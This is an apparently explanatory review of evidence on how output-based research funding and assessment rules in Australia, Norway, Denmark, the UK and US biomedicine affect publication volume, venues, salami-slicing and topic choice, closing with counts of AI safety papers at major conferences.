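Butler divided the indexed journals into four equal groups according to how often other researchers cited their papers. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28% in the most-cited group of journals, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited group. In the preceding period the shares had changed much less, apart from a 22% rise in the third group. Faster growth in the less-cited journals is what one would expect from a formula that rewarded every refereed article equally, since less selective journals are easier to get into. Universities varied a great deal. The University of Adelaide's share rose by 23% in the top group and 206% in the bottom one, while the University of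 Sydney's growth was much more even.

The more serious charge concerned citations. Australia's share of indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade, according to Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, but its citation impact had fallen from sixth place among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. As *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) explains, her measure was a ratio:

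relative citation impact = share of the world's citations / share of the world's papers

A country scores 1 if its share of the world's citations equals its share of the world's papers. Suppose a country has 2% of both. Its researchers then write 25% more papers, and the extra papers attract half as many citations each, on average, as the old ones. The country now has about 2.5% of the papers and 2.25% of the citations, so its score falls to 0.9. It still has all its earlier research, plus some new work that other people use, but its average paper is cited less. A decline in this ratio can therefore mean that researchers are neglecting good work, or only that they are adding modest work to it.

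Fourteen years later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the quality of Australian research had risen along with its share of output, so its total impact had grown greatly. They also tried to reconstruct Butler's data and had difficulty finding the decline even there. They concluded that if output-based funding had any effect on quality, it was positive.

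The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies, including Ben Martin's *When social scientists disagree* and Diana Hicks's *What year? Difficulties in identifying the effect of policy on university output*. The date matters because the government first divided money by publication counts in the mid-1990s, using papers from 1993 and 1994, but Australia had already dropped to tenth place by 1993. Unless universities changed their behaviour in anticipation, the formula cannot have caused that fall. Butler herself blamed a growing culture of evaluation more broadly, and compared two universities that had changed how they managed research in the late 1980s. An evaluation culture has no clear starting date, which makes her explanation more plausible but harder to test.

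A longer time series helps in checking whether a decline lasted, but it also covers more other changes, so the effect of one policy is harder to identify. Australia, for example, roughly tripled the payment per publication in 2001 and replaced its formula in 2010 with a system that relied partly on expert review. An improvement over such a period may have happened because of the formula, despite it or for unrelated reasons.

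Changes in the databases also make publication counts harder to compare over time. In 2018 a group of Australian universities announced that the country's output in the Web of Science had more than doubled in a decade. Anne-Wil Harzing pointed out in a blog post, *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018), that the database had expanded too. Butler's use of shares partly avoids this problem, because new journals add papers from every country, but Australia's share can still rise if an unusually large proportion of the papers in those journals are Australian.

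A convincing causal argument would also have to show how a national policy changed what individual researchers did, and how those changes added up to the national trend. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, makes this point about the Australian case. Butler's finding that many universities passed the money down is a start on such an argument. A stronger test would compare researchers at those universities with researchers at universities that kept the money in a central budget.

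Butler is probably right that Australian universities turned disproportionately to less-cited journals in the 1990s. Her critics' data undermine the claim that the funding formula did lasting damage to Australia's citation impact, but do not show that it helped.

Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, analysed the records of about 28 million researchers from 1980 to 2013 and found that those who published more also had, on average, a larger proportion of their papers among the most cited 1%. This comparison cannot show what would happen if someone were pushed to publish more, because talented researchers and large laboratories may produce both more papers and better ones.

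Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations* that Norway designed its indicator with the Australian experience in mind. The indicator gives one point for an article in an ordinary scholarly journal and three for one in a leading journal, and co-authors share the points. Committees of researchers choose the leading venues, which may account for no more than about a fifth of a field's publications.

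When Norway linked funding to publication counts, its researchers published more papers of roughly the same quality. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch's *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (2016) found that Norway's citation impact remained stable and that its researchers did not shift toward the least-cited journals. It contrasted this with Australia, where Butler had described a decline in citation impact. A reply in the same journal, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), argued that the article's own evidence contradicted its conclusion that the Norwegian model had performed better. The contrast is also weaker if Australia's decline did not happen as Butler described.

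The triple reward does not seem to have shifted Norwegian researchers toward leading venues either. Between 2004 and 2012, the average number of publications per publishing researcher rose by 20% in ordinary venues and by 10% in leading ones. Newcomers to publishing may have lowered the second figure. Aagaard and colleagues point out that the designers introduced the two levels mainly to prevent harm, so stable quality may count as success.

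Denmark adopted a similar system in 2009. Some of those involved told researchers they had chosen it as the model that "would cause the least damage". Points determined 1% of the universities' block grant in 2010 and 6% in 2018. *Quantitative quality* (Deutz, Drachen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a point was worth about €200 in 2010 and €2,000 in 2014. Heads of department sometimes told their staff to earn at least two points a year, though the system was not meant to be applied to individuals.

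Deutz and colleagues found that Danish researchers in the natural sciences and technology increased the share of their articles in higher-tier journals by about ten percentage points between 2009 and 2019, to 48%. Social scientists made a similar shift, starting a few years later. Health researchers did not, perhaps because they had long competed for places in high-impact journals. A national points system might likewise have little effect on machine learning researchers, who already compete for places at selective conferences. Conference papers made up about a fifth of Danish publications in the natural sciences and technology, and the share of these papers in higher-tier venues rose by only about 2% from 2013 to 2019.

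Some of the shift toward higher-tier journals may have occurred because the committees moved journals into those tiers. The higher tiers contained 12.8% of listed journals in 2009 and 16.1% in 2019. Deutz and colleagues consider this increase of about three points too small to explain a ten-point shift in articles. But in relative terms, the higher tiers' share of journals and their share of articles in the natural sciences and technology both grew by about a quarter. If the promoted journals published about as many Danish papers as the others in those tiers, much of the shift could have occurred without anyone submitting to a different journal.

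Books provide better evidence that behaviour changed. Between 2013 and 2019, the proportion of monographs and anthology chapters with higher-tier publishers rose by four percentage points, while the proportion of publishers in that tier fell slightly. Deutz and colleagues say their data cannot establish cause and effect. Their figures begin in the year Denmark introduced the system, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

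Researchers can also publish less in a venue because it earns no points. *Measuring changes in publication patterns* (Sīle and Vanderstraeten, 2019) studied education researchers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden from 2005 to 2014. These researchers write for teachers and policymakers as well as other academics. In 2009 Sweden introduced a national funding system whose publication measures covered only articles and reviews in the Web of Science, and the university introduced its own system based on the Norwegian model. Over the decade, the number of journal articles the researchers published grew faster than the number of book chapters, and they wrote fewer reports.

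The education researchers' turn to journals in Gothenburg is the closest parallel to the doctoral student whose most useful work might be a report for a regulator, but they may have made it for reasons unrelated to funding, such as a wish to reach colleagues abroad. Another study found that the mix of books, chapters and articles from Uppsala University's humanities faculty remained stable from 2006 to 2013. Sīle and Vanderstraeten think current evidence doesn't justify blaming funding systems for changes like the one in Gothenburg. They also stress that people who value international articles will see that change as progress, while people who value contact with schools will see it as a loss.

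### Splitting results into more papers

Funding rules affect how much a researcher or university can gain from salami-slicing, which means splitting one study into several papers. In Australia in 2002, publishing one study as two articles would have raised the university's payment from about A$3,300 to A$6,600. In Norway, splitting a study that could have appeared in a leading journal into two ordinary articles would reduce its points from three to two, but splitting a study that could only appear in an ordinary journal would double its points. Extra credit for selective venues therefore does little to discourage slicing except for the best work. Sharing points among co-authors removes the advantage of adding names to a paper, but not that of writing two papers instead of one.

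It is hard to tell whether researchers take up these opportunities, because a short paper may contain everything its readers need, and two papers from one project may answer different questions. Investigators can look for slicing in three ways, but each can mislead them.

The most direct way to detect slicing is to search for papers by the same team that use the same data, methods and hypotheses. Someone must then read the papers and judge whether one paper would have served readers better. A large dataset can legitimately support dozens of studies, so shared data alone is weak evidence of slicing. Baccini calls slicing the best-known way to pad a publication record and the hardest to document. He mentions a group of Italian medical researchers with 39 papers under investigation for duplicate publication, ten of which journals had already retracted. Such duplication can mislead doctors, because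 anyone pooling the results of several studies may count the same patients twice. Cases like this show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or whether an assessment rule caused it.

A second method is to measure how much each paper contains. If slicing had become widespread, papers should have become thinner, but in the life sciences they have grown. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) cites an analysis showing that articles from 2013 had more figures and far more supplementary material than articles from the early 1990s. Length is less informative at machine learning conferences, which limit the number of pages, so it would make more sense there to count the experiments in each paper or the models tested.

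The third method is to adjust each researcher's output for co-authors. Leibel shows why this matters with a simple formula. If N researchers produce P different papers with an average of k authors each, the average number of papers on a CV is

(P × k) / N

Suppose ten researchers who each used to write one paper alone still produce ten papers in total, but now put five of their names on each. They now average five papers each, although the group has published no more. To correct for this, investigators can divide the credit for each paper among its authors. The simplest method is to divide it equally, so that each of five co-authors receives 0.2 of a paper.

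*Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) examined more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. The number of papers they published in their first fifteen years had increased in recent decades, but so had the number of co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, they found no increase, even among researchers who had started publishing after 1980.

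Leibel extended the comparison to more recent careers, using data on more than 200,000 researchers in five broad fields who had published for at least ten years. Because early-career researchers often do more than an equal share of the work, he also used methods that divide credit unequally. Newer researchers had more papers than earlier ones at the same stage, but their output was flat or falling in every field after credit was divided among coauthors. Increased coauthorship could therefore also explain the growing publication records of biologists hired by the CNRS in France, which some researchers had interpreted as a sign of slicing. However, a study of leading American sociology departments found that output had risen even after adjustment.

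Leibel's five fields did not include computer science, but the earlier *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found the same pattern there. The median author's adjusted output fell from 0.5 papers a year in 1990 to 0.33 in 2012, and even at the 99th percentile it fell from 2 to 1.8. These data end before the recent surge in machine learning papers and before researchers had AI tools to help write them, so they cannot rule out a later increase in slicing.

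Flat adjusted output is good evidence that slicing did not drive the long rise in publication counts, but it does not show that slicing is rare. If a typical study now took twice as much work as it did in 1996, and researchers responded by publishing each study in two halves, their adjusted output would be unchanged even though every study had been split. An increase in adjusted output would also be ambiguous, because better software or more assistants could let researchers complete more studies.

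The most direct test of whether a funding rule encourages slicing comes from Norway, where Aagaard and colleagues looked for "salami publishing" after the country introduced its indicator and found no evidence of it. They studied national patterns and accepted that individuals may have behaved badly, but too rarely to affect those patterns. Norway also gave co-authors only a share of each paper's points and rewarded leading venues more, so the result may not apply to a committee that simply counts papers. Causal evidence on slicing is thin because there is no comparable test of a scheme with stronger incentives to slice.

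Adding honorary authors, people named on a paper without having made a real contribution, may be an easier way to lengthen publication lists than slicing. Where every author receives full credit, adding a colleague's name takes little effort and immediately lengthens that colleague's list. In a survey that Baccini cites, about 30% of respondents in economics and just over 40% in medicine said that their papers had carried honorary authors. He also quotes an official of Italy's evaluation agency, who described a head of department asking colleagues to add inactive staff to their papers. This raises the number of papers per CV without changing the research or dividing it into smaller pieces.

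### The studies compared

The table's last column rates how well each study supports a claim about the effects of assessment, not the quality of the study's data.

| Study | Design | Effect on volume | Effect on venue | Strength of causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, Australia | Before and after, with hospitals and government agencies for comparison | Large rise at universities | Fastest growth in the least-cited journals | Moderate for volume and venue; weak for a fall in citation impact |
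| van den Besselaar and colleagues, Australia | Reanalysis with longer time series | Rise | Higher research quality; no separate result for venue | Good against a lasting decline in impact; weak for a benefit |
| Aagaard and colleagues, Norway | Before and after, with surveys and case studies | Points up 82% | Little change | Weak to moderate, because research funding also grew |
| Deutz and colleagues, Denmark | Trends from the first year of the scheme | Journal articles up from 12,773 to 20,643 | Shift to higher tiers, except in health | Weak, with no earlier data and a changing list of journals |
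| Banal-Estañol and colleagues, UK | Synthetic controls built from American universities | Total up; no significant change per author | More papers in top journals, mainly from elite universities | Strongest design, but only for economics and business |
| Checchi et al., 31 OECD countries | Countries with and without schemes, before and after | Temporary rise | Not reported; some effect on citations | Moderate, at the level of whole countries |
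| Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, several countries | Before and after new incentives | More submissions to *Science* | More papers in *Science* | Weak to moderate, for a single journal |
| Sīle and Vanderstraeten, Gothenburg | Trends in one field at one university | More journal articles | Fewer reports | Weak |
| Fanelli and Larivière, many fields | Comparison of researchers across a century | More papers per CV; no rise after adjusting for co-authors | Not studied | None for any particular rule; good evidence against slicing as the main cause of longer CVs |
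| Leibel, five fields | Comparison of researchers who started in different years | More papers per CV; flat or falling after adjustment | Not studied | None for any particular rule; extends the same finding to recent careers |

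## Do assessment rules change which topics researchers choose?

Assessment probably affects topic choice in some settings, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it affects how many papers researchers publish. The best evidence comes from American biomedicine, where scientists with long, forgiving appointments moved to newer subjects than similar scientists on ordinary grants did. In the UK, a tougher national assessment did not measurably shift research from economics to business. None of the studies covers AI safety, and most describe patterns without isolating a cause.

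Complaints about assessment often combine three claims. The first is that assessment favours safe topics, where a publishable result is likely. The second is that it favours fashionable topics, where many people already work and reviewers know what a good paper looks like. The third is that it disfavours useful topics, whose results somebody outside the field needs. But a safe or fashionable topic can also be useful, and a fashionable topic can be risky. The doctoral student's attack on a chatbot is safe and fashionable, and the engineer who has to patch the chatbot would also call it useful. The student's long study of safeguards is risky, and would still be risky if a dozen other groups made the topic fashionable by taking it up.

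### How to detect a change of topic

Changes of topic are harder to measure than numbers of papers, which anyone with a database can count. An investigator has to decide what a topic is, measure the distance between two of them, and estimate what people would have worked on under other rules. Projects that researchers considered and dropped leave no record. *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use*, a literature review written for a British inquiry into research metrics, warns that a retreat from risky topics may be harder to recognise than the pursuit of higher scores.

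Investigators can study researchers' choice of topics using keywords, references or the text itself. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with terms from a standard list, so an investigator can check how recently a term first appeared and how many terms a scientist's earlier and later papers share. Papers that cite the same works probably concern the same topic. Software can score how similar two texts are, such as a call for proposals and an applicant's earlier papers.

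A more elaborate measure looks for sources that nobody has combined before. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, list every pair of journals that a paper cites and pick out the pairs that no paper had cited together since 1980. Each new pair adds to the paper's score according to how far apart the two journals are:

novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all new pairs

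Cosine similarity measures how much two journals overlap in the other journals they are cited alongside. Suppose papers cite journal A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity is 33 / (√34 × √49), or about 0.81, so citing A and B together for the first time adds only 0.19 to a paper's score. A new pair would add 1 if the two journals had never been cited alongside any of the same journals. A 2004 paper on a microscope technique for mapping brain tissue cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, all joining a materials science journal to one in biology or neuroscience, and the paper scored almost 9, enough for the top 1% of its field.

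The measure detects unusual mixtures of sources, so a paper that asks an entirely new question using a familiar mixture scores zero. Of the papers that Wang and colleagues examined, 89% scored zero.

### Safe topics

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit, funds biomedical scientists on very different terms from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that most of their colleagues depend on. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this difference to study how incentives affect the direction of research.

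| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What it pays for | A person, who is free to change projects | A project with results specified in advance |
| Basis for renewal | Five papers chosen by the scientist, and a short plan | A long list of accomplishments |
| Early failure | Mostly tolerated | Often fatal to renewal |
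| Feedback | Oral defence before leading scientists, and annual meetings | Written critiques of varying quality |

HHMI seems to keep its promise to tolerate early failure. About 15% of its scientists lost their appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still needed NIH money. They dropped anyone without a good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments.

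In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimate, HHMI appointments raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists' topics changed too. They used newer keywords than the prize winners, and the keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier ones. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier projects, though scientists who publish 39% more papers would probably have more flops anyway. The 35% and 39% figures come from different statistical models, so it is hard to tell whether the proportion of flops rose.

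The two groups' output was about the same for the first three years after the appointments. It differed only from the fourth or fifth year, so an evaluation at the end of a typical three-year grant would have found no benefit.

HHMI gave its scientists time, freedom, good advice and a lot of money all at once, and the study cannot separate the effects of each. Per dollar of funding, HHMI scientists did not publish more than the others. Azoulay and colleagues argue that money explains the change of topics less well than it explains the number of papers. This is plausible, although a rich laboratory can also afford to try more things. The selection panel may also have chosen people who were about to branch out anyway. Adventurous scientists are less likely to have selected themselves, because universities nominated candidates for a limited number of places. The study is therefore fairly good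 causal evidence that generous, patient support leads outstanding scientists to explore. It is only indirect evidence about the effects of counting output, because NIH panels judge detailed proposals rather than just counting papers.

Tenure, the permanent job that American universities grant or refuse after several years' probation, gives a much larger group of researchers some of the same security. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracked 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. Output rose steeply and peaked, on average, in the year before tenure. Colleagues' publication rates were also most alike that year, as one would expect if everyone were working toward a similar threshold. After tenure, output held steady in laboratory sciences and fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political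 science.

Tripodi and colleagues found that after tenure, a growing share of academics' papers combined sources in atypical ways, while a shrinking share reached the most-cited 5% of their field. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and nearly all of them also continued an old one.

This fits the idea that job security encourages risk, but the evidence on topics is much weaker than the evidence on output. Novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure. Tripodi and colleagues found no comparable peak in output among graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to US government laboratories. That comparison leaves open whether the novelty of those graduates' work also rose, and researchers may simply range more widely as they get older. Many people would start a new topic in any five-year period. The sample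 also leaves out everyone who was refused tenure, some of whom may have taken risks too early.

The same data give some comfort to defenders of assessment. Academics tended to produce their most-cited paper before tenure, when the pressure was greatest.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) uses data from biomedical chemistry to quantify why a career-minded scientist might avoid unexplored topics. It builds a network from 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same paper mentions both. Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links in new papers repeated known ones, about 12% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a chemical new to the network.

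Papers with only repeated links received 8.4 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.0, and papers with a new chemical 12.9. Those averages cover only published projects, so a scientist who wants as many citations as possible would multiply each one by the chance of publication. If a repeat project has an 80% chance of publication, a project with a new link needs at least a 61% chance to match its expected citations, and one with a new chemical needs 52%. Foster and colleagues think the true chances are lower, which would make repetition the better choice, but this is a guess because the database doesn't include failed projects.

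They also found that the mix of strategies barely changed over 25 years, which can be read as evidence for or against the claim that formal assessment makes scientists more cautious. Assessment spread through several countries in that period, so if the claim were true, the share of new links might have fallen. But the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times, and scientists did not shift toward trying them.

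Assessors may also undervalue novel work once it is published. Wang and colleagues tracked citations to research articles from 2001 in every field for 14 years. Papers with novelty scores in the top 1% of their field had about 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1%, a chance of roughly 1.4 in 100 instead of 1 in 100. They were also more likely than other papers to end up among the least cited.

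Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited over their first two years, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years. Most of the eventual advantage came from citations in other fields. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of recent citations per article, was 18% lower than that of comparable papers. Poor quality would not explain why the papers did so well later, though it could explain the slow start and the lower-impact journals.

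A committee that judges a young researcher by journal prestige and early citations will therefore tend to mark down novel work. Wang and colleagues did not test whether researchers notice this scoring bias and choose other topics.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that science rewards novelty too much. *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues that scientists gain so much by claiming novelty that the literature has filled with weak claims of it, and too few people check old results. Both complaints could be accurate, since a bold claim of novelty may help a paper get past an editor while an unfamiliar mix of methods counts against it. If so, replication is risky for a career even though the work is routine.

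Of the three claims, the one about safe topics has the most support. The studies' best-supported finding is that patience and security are associated with more exploration. They have not shown that a particular counting rule made researchers more cautious.

### Fashionable topics and approved journals

Hill and Stein's model implies that researchers would crowd onto promising questions even without formal assessment. The claim that assessment rules affect topic choice must therefore be that they add to this crowding, most likely through lists of approved venues.

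In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) examined a ranked list of journals that British business schools use in hiring and promotion. They compared three leading business schools with three centres for innovation studies, a field that draws on economics, sociology, engineering and policy. The top journals on the list covered a narrower range of disciplines than those lower down. The innovation centres were more interdisciplinary than the business schools and scored worse on the list, but citation measures did not support the business schools' lead.

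Rafols and colleagues studied six units in one country, so their results show that a ranking can penalise work that falls between disciplines, but not how often this happens. They expect researchers to become "more compliant with disciplinary authority over time", but they measured scores, not changes in what anyone studied.

Earlier attempts to find a bias against interdisciplinary work gave mixed results. Rafols and colleagues describe an analysis of 257 reviews of American grant proposals in which more interdisciplinary projects got somewhat lower grades (a correlation of 0.29). An assessment of 185 physics programmes at Dutch universities showed no bias. In a large survey about the UK's 1996 national assessment, 51% of researchers thought it inhibited interdisciplinary work and 24% thought it promoted it, but the study found no evidence of systematic discrimination. *Evaluation practices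 and effects of indicator use* describes a worldwide survey of demographers, who showed no tendency to narrow their reading or publishing to a single discipline.

The best test of whether a national scheme moved people between fields found no effect. Critics had predicted that the REF, the UK's national assessment, would push researchers from economics into business topics, because the panel judging economics had a reputation for higher standards. Banal-Estañol and colleagues tested this with the same matched American universities they used to study the number of papers. Economics papers became a smaller share of British output in the two fields after 2008, but the share also fell in the United States, so a study of Britain alone might have wrongly blamed the REF.

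The British economics share averaged about 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the American matches from 2009 to 2014, the opposite of what critics had feared. In a simpler comparison of national averages, it was 0.8 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Universities responded to the two panels mainly by changing where they sent their work. The number submitting to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014, and many of those that left sent their economists' papers to the business panel instead. Six universities made that move between the 2008 and 2014 assessments. Their economics share fell relative to that of universities that stayed, and a smaller proportion of their economics papers appeared in top journals. These six had received the lowest scores from the economics panel in 2008, so they may already have been giving up on the subject.

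Banal-Estañol and colleagues identified a paper's field from the category of its journal. This method would detect an economist's move into marketing, but not a switch from an unorthodox economic theory to a mainstream one. Other researchers have claimed that the second kind of change did happen. Rafols and colleagues cite work by Harley and Lee suggesting that British economics departments narrowed their hiring to favour mainstream economists, which would be a selection effect. Banal-Estañol and colleagues mention a study by Guizzo and co-authors, who argue that the REF altered the research decisions of macroeconomists, especially women, junior staff and people at less prestigious universities. The claim about fashionable topics therefore has some support within disciplines, but the one strong test of movement between disciplines did not support it.

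### The cost of moving a scientist

Researchers may also ignore assessment rules because changing topics is hard. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject and calls for proposals on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate that it takes substantial funding to change a scientist's direction even slightly. According to the American Economic Association's summary, a call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the money on offer.

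Estimates of how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction varied between drafts. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes a draft in which a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, described a draft in which scientists would change direction for an award about 65% larger than they might otherwise have received, and many returned to their old interests when the money ran out. The two figures may measure different things, and neither is reliable enough to quote as the amount needed.

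If moving an established biomedical scientist to a new topic costs anything like that much, a publication bonus of a few hundred or a few thousand euros will not be enough. This makes the British null result less surprising and suggests looking for effects among people who have not yet settled on a topic. A doctoral student has no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation in an old subject to lose, so a hiring committee's preferences could influence her choice of topic much more easily than a grant could influence her supervisor's.

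Steering researchers toward particular topics is not always wasteful. Myers estimated that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. A funder who knows which questions need answers can pay researchers to work on them, but this takes far more money than small changes in an assessment formula provide.

### Useful topics

The claim that assessment drives researchers away from useful topics matters most to a regulator waiting for an answer, but it has been studied the least. All the main studies above measure success by citations, journals or novelty. Citations record use by other researchers, so a study that settled a safety rule but was never cited again would count as a failure in the HHMI data.

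The limited evidence comes mostly from surveys and interviews, and *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* collects several examples. In the survey of demographers, rewards for individual productivity were associated with less effort to translate research for policymakers. A study of the UK's 1996 assessment found that some research managers "actively discouraged" publication in professional journals, which practitioners read. Staff in British university education departments felt that performance indicators gave more weight to academic papers than to applied research and writing for teachers. In Australia, Laudel and Gläser asked researchers in 21 disciplines which kinds of publication mattered most to them. In ten disciplines, the top four differed from the four that the national formula counted.

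These accounts are consistent with the decline in reports at Gothenburg, and together they make it plausible that counting papers discourages researchers from writing for outsiders. But this evidence concerns how researchers present their work and how much time they spend explaining it, not which topics they choose. An education researcher who stops writing for teachers may still study the same classrooms. Teachers lose out, but a department could fix that by giving credit for reports, without persuading anyone to change topic.

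To test whether assessment rules change which topics researchers choose, an investigator would need a list of questions that practitioners or officials wanted answered, compiled independently of what researchers were publishing. The investigator could then check whether work on those questions shrank after an assessment rule changed, compared with places that kept the old rule. None of the studies described here had such a list.

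Assessors who tried to reward usefulness directly could still be bad at predicting it. Azoulay and colleagues tell the story of Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant's effort on it anyway. The technique led to mice that serve as models of human disease, and to a Nobel Prize in 2007. People tell this story because the gamble paid off, and we don't know how many similar gambles failed as reviewers expected. But it does show that a determined researcher can use money awarded for less risky work to pay for something else, which is one reason assessment rules may be less strict in practice than on paper.

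### What carries over to a fast field with private money

The finding that patient funding encourages exploration probably applies to machine learning, but the timescales may not. HHMI scientists needed four or five years to pull ahead, about as long as a doctorate. Machine learning has a major conference deadline every four months, so citations may accumulate faster, which would shorten the wait for recognition. But regulators could also make decisions sooner, so even this shorter wait might be too long for the people who need the results.

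Changing topic is probably easier for AI researchers than for biomedical researchers. A biologist who moves from yeast to mice needs new animals, equipment and skills, while someone who moves from attacking chatbots to testing safeguards can reuse much of their code. If so, Myers's estimates overstate how hard AI researchers are to redirect, and modest incentives, good or bad, would have larger effects than in biomedicine. Topics that need a lot of computing power are an exception, because a researcher cannot switch to them without finding funding.

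Young researchers may also have more influence over the field's direction. *Breaking the gatekeepers*, an opinion article about science funding, contrasts biomedicine, where older scientists dominate, with AI, where early-career researchers often lead. Its examples include Alex Krizhevsky, who was a graduate student in 2012 when he led the development of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system. A few famous successes don't show that the contrast holds generally. If it does, the people who set the direction of AI research are those whose careers depend most on hiring committees, whereas many of their counterparts in biomedicine have had secure jobs for decades.

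The tenure findings apply least well to AI safety, since many of its researchers work at companies, nonprofits or government institutes that do not offer tenure. Repeating the novelty studies would also require a different measure, because one based on pairs of journals will miss much of what is new in a field that publishes mainly at conferences.

Private money could weaken the influence of academic assessment. *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* summarises the sociologist Richard Whitley's argument that evaluation systems shape research most where researchers have few other sources of judgement and money. An AI safety researcher whose work does not suit a tenure committee may find a company or foundation that will support it. But the same review warns that when different assessors adopt similar criteria, organisations concentrate on meeting them. A company that recruits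 by counting papers at top conferences gives a doctoral student the same reasons to choose a quick attack paper as a university does, even if it would not count her papers after hiring her.

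## Which AI safety topics get published, and do they match what experts say is needed?

Published AI safety topics only partly match what experts say is needed. At the main AI conferences, most safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Experts who rated the field's technical topics in early 2025 put tests for dangerous capabilities near the top, but those conferences publish hardly any papers on them. This mismatch is large, but it is weak evidence that assessment distorts the field, because much of the work the experts wanted appears elsewhere or stays private. The evidence also consists only of paper counts and expert opinions, with no comparison of researchers under different assessment rules.

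Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses, as the doctoral student would with her attack on a chatbot. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out something harmful, such as a cyberattack, or give someone serious help with it.

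### Counting the papers

The most detailed count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racial harm, especially harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics and society.

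They define safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They count research on discrimination, privacy loss and similar harms to people as ethics. Work on making ordinary models reliable or explainable goes into a third class, and everything else goes into a fourth.

A language model classified the papers in two stages, using only their titles and abstracts. In the first stage, it assigned each paper to a class, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and labeled 3,172 papers as safety. In the second stage, another version of the model scored how central safety was to each of these papers, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 safety papers. The model then gave each paper one main topic from a list of 19 and recorded its methods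 and evidence.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples of papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them at the first stage. On whether a paper passed the second stage they agreed 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be luck. A common correction for luck is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

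Two judges who both pass most papers will often agree even if they choose at random. Based on the published figures, chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement here. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided choices, is 0.79.

The same figures imply that the second model passed roughly nine papers in ten, compared with 77% for the study's model, so nearly all the disagreements must have been about papers that the study's model dropped. One author reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the study's model in 29. This offers some reassurance, but only limited evidence, because there was a single reviewer, who had a stake in the study. If every paper from the first stage had counted, safety would make up 4.6% of the six years' papers instead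 of 3.1%.

The growth in safety papers is too large for this uncertainty to matter much. Their number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). By then there were more papers on safety than on ethics, which had 1,213.

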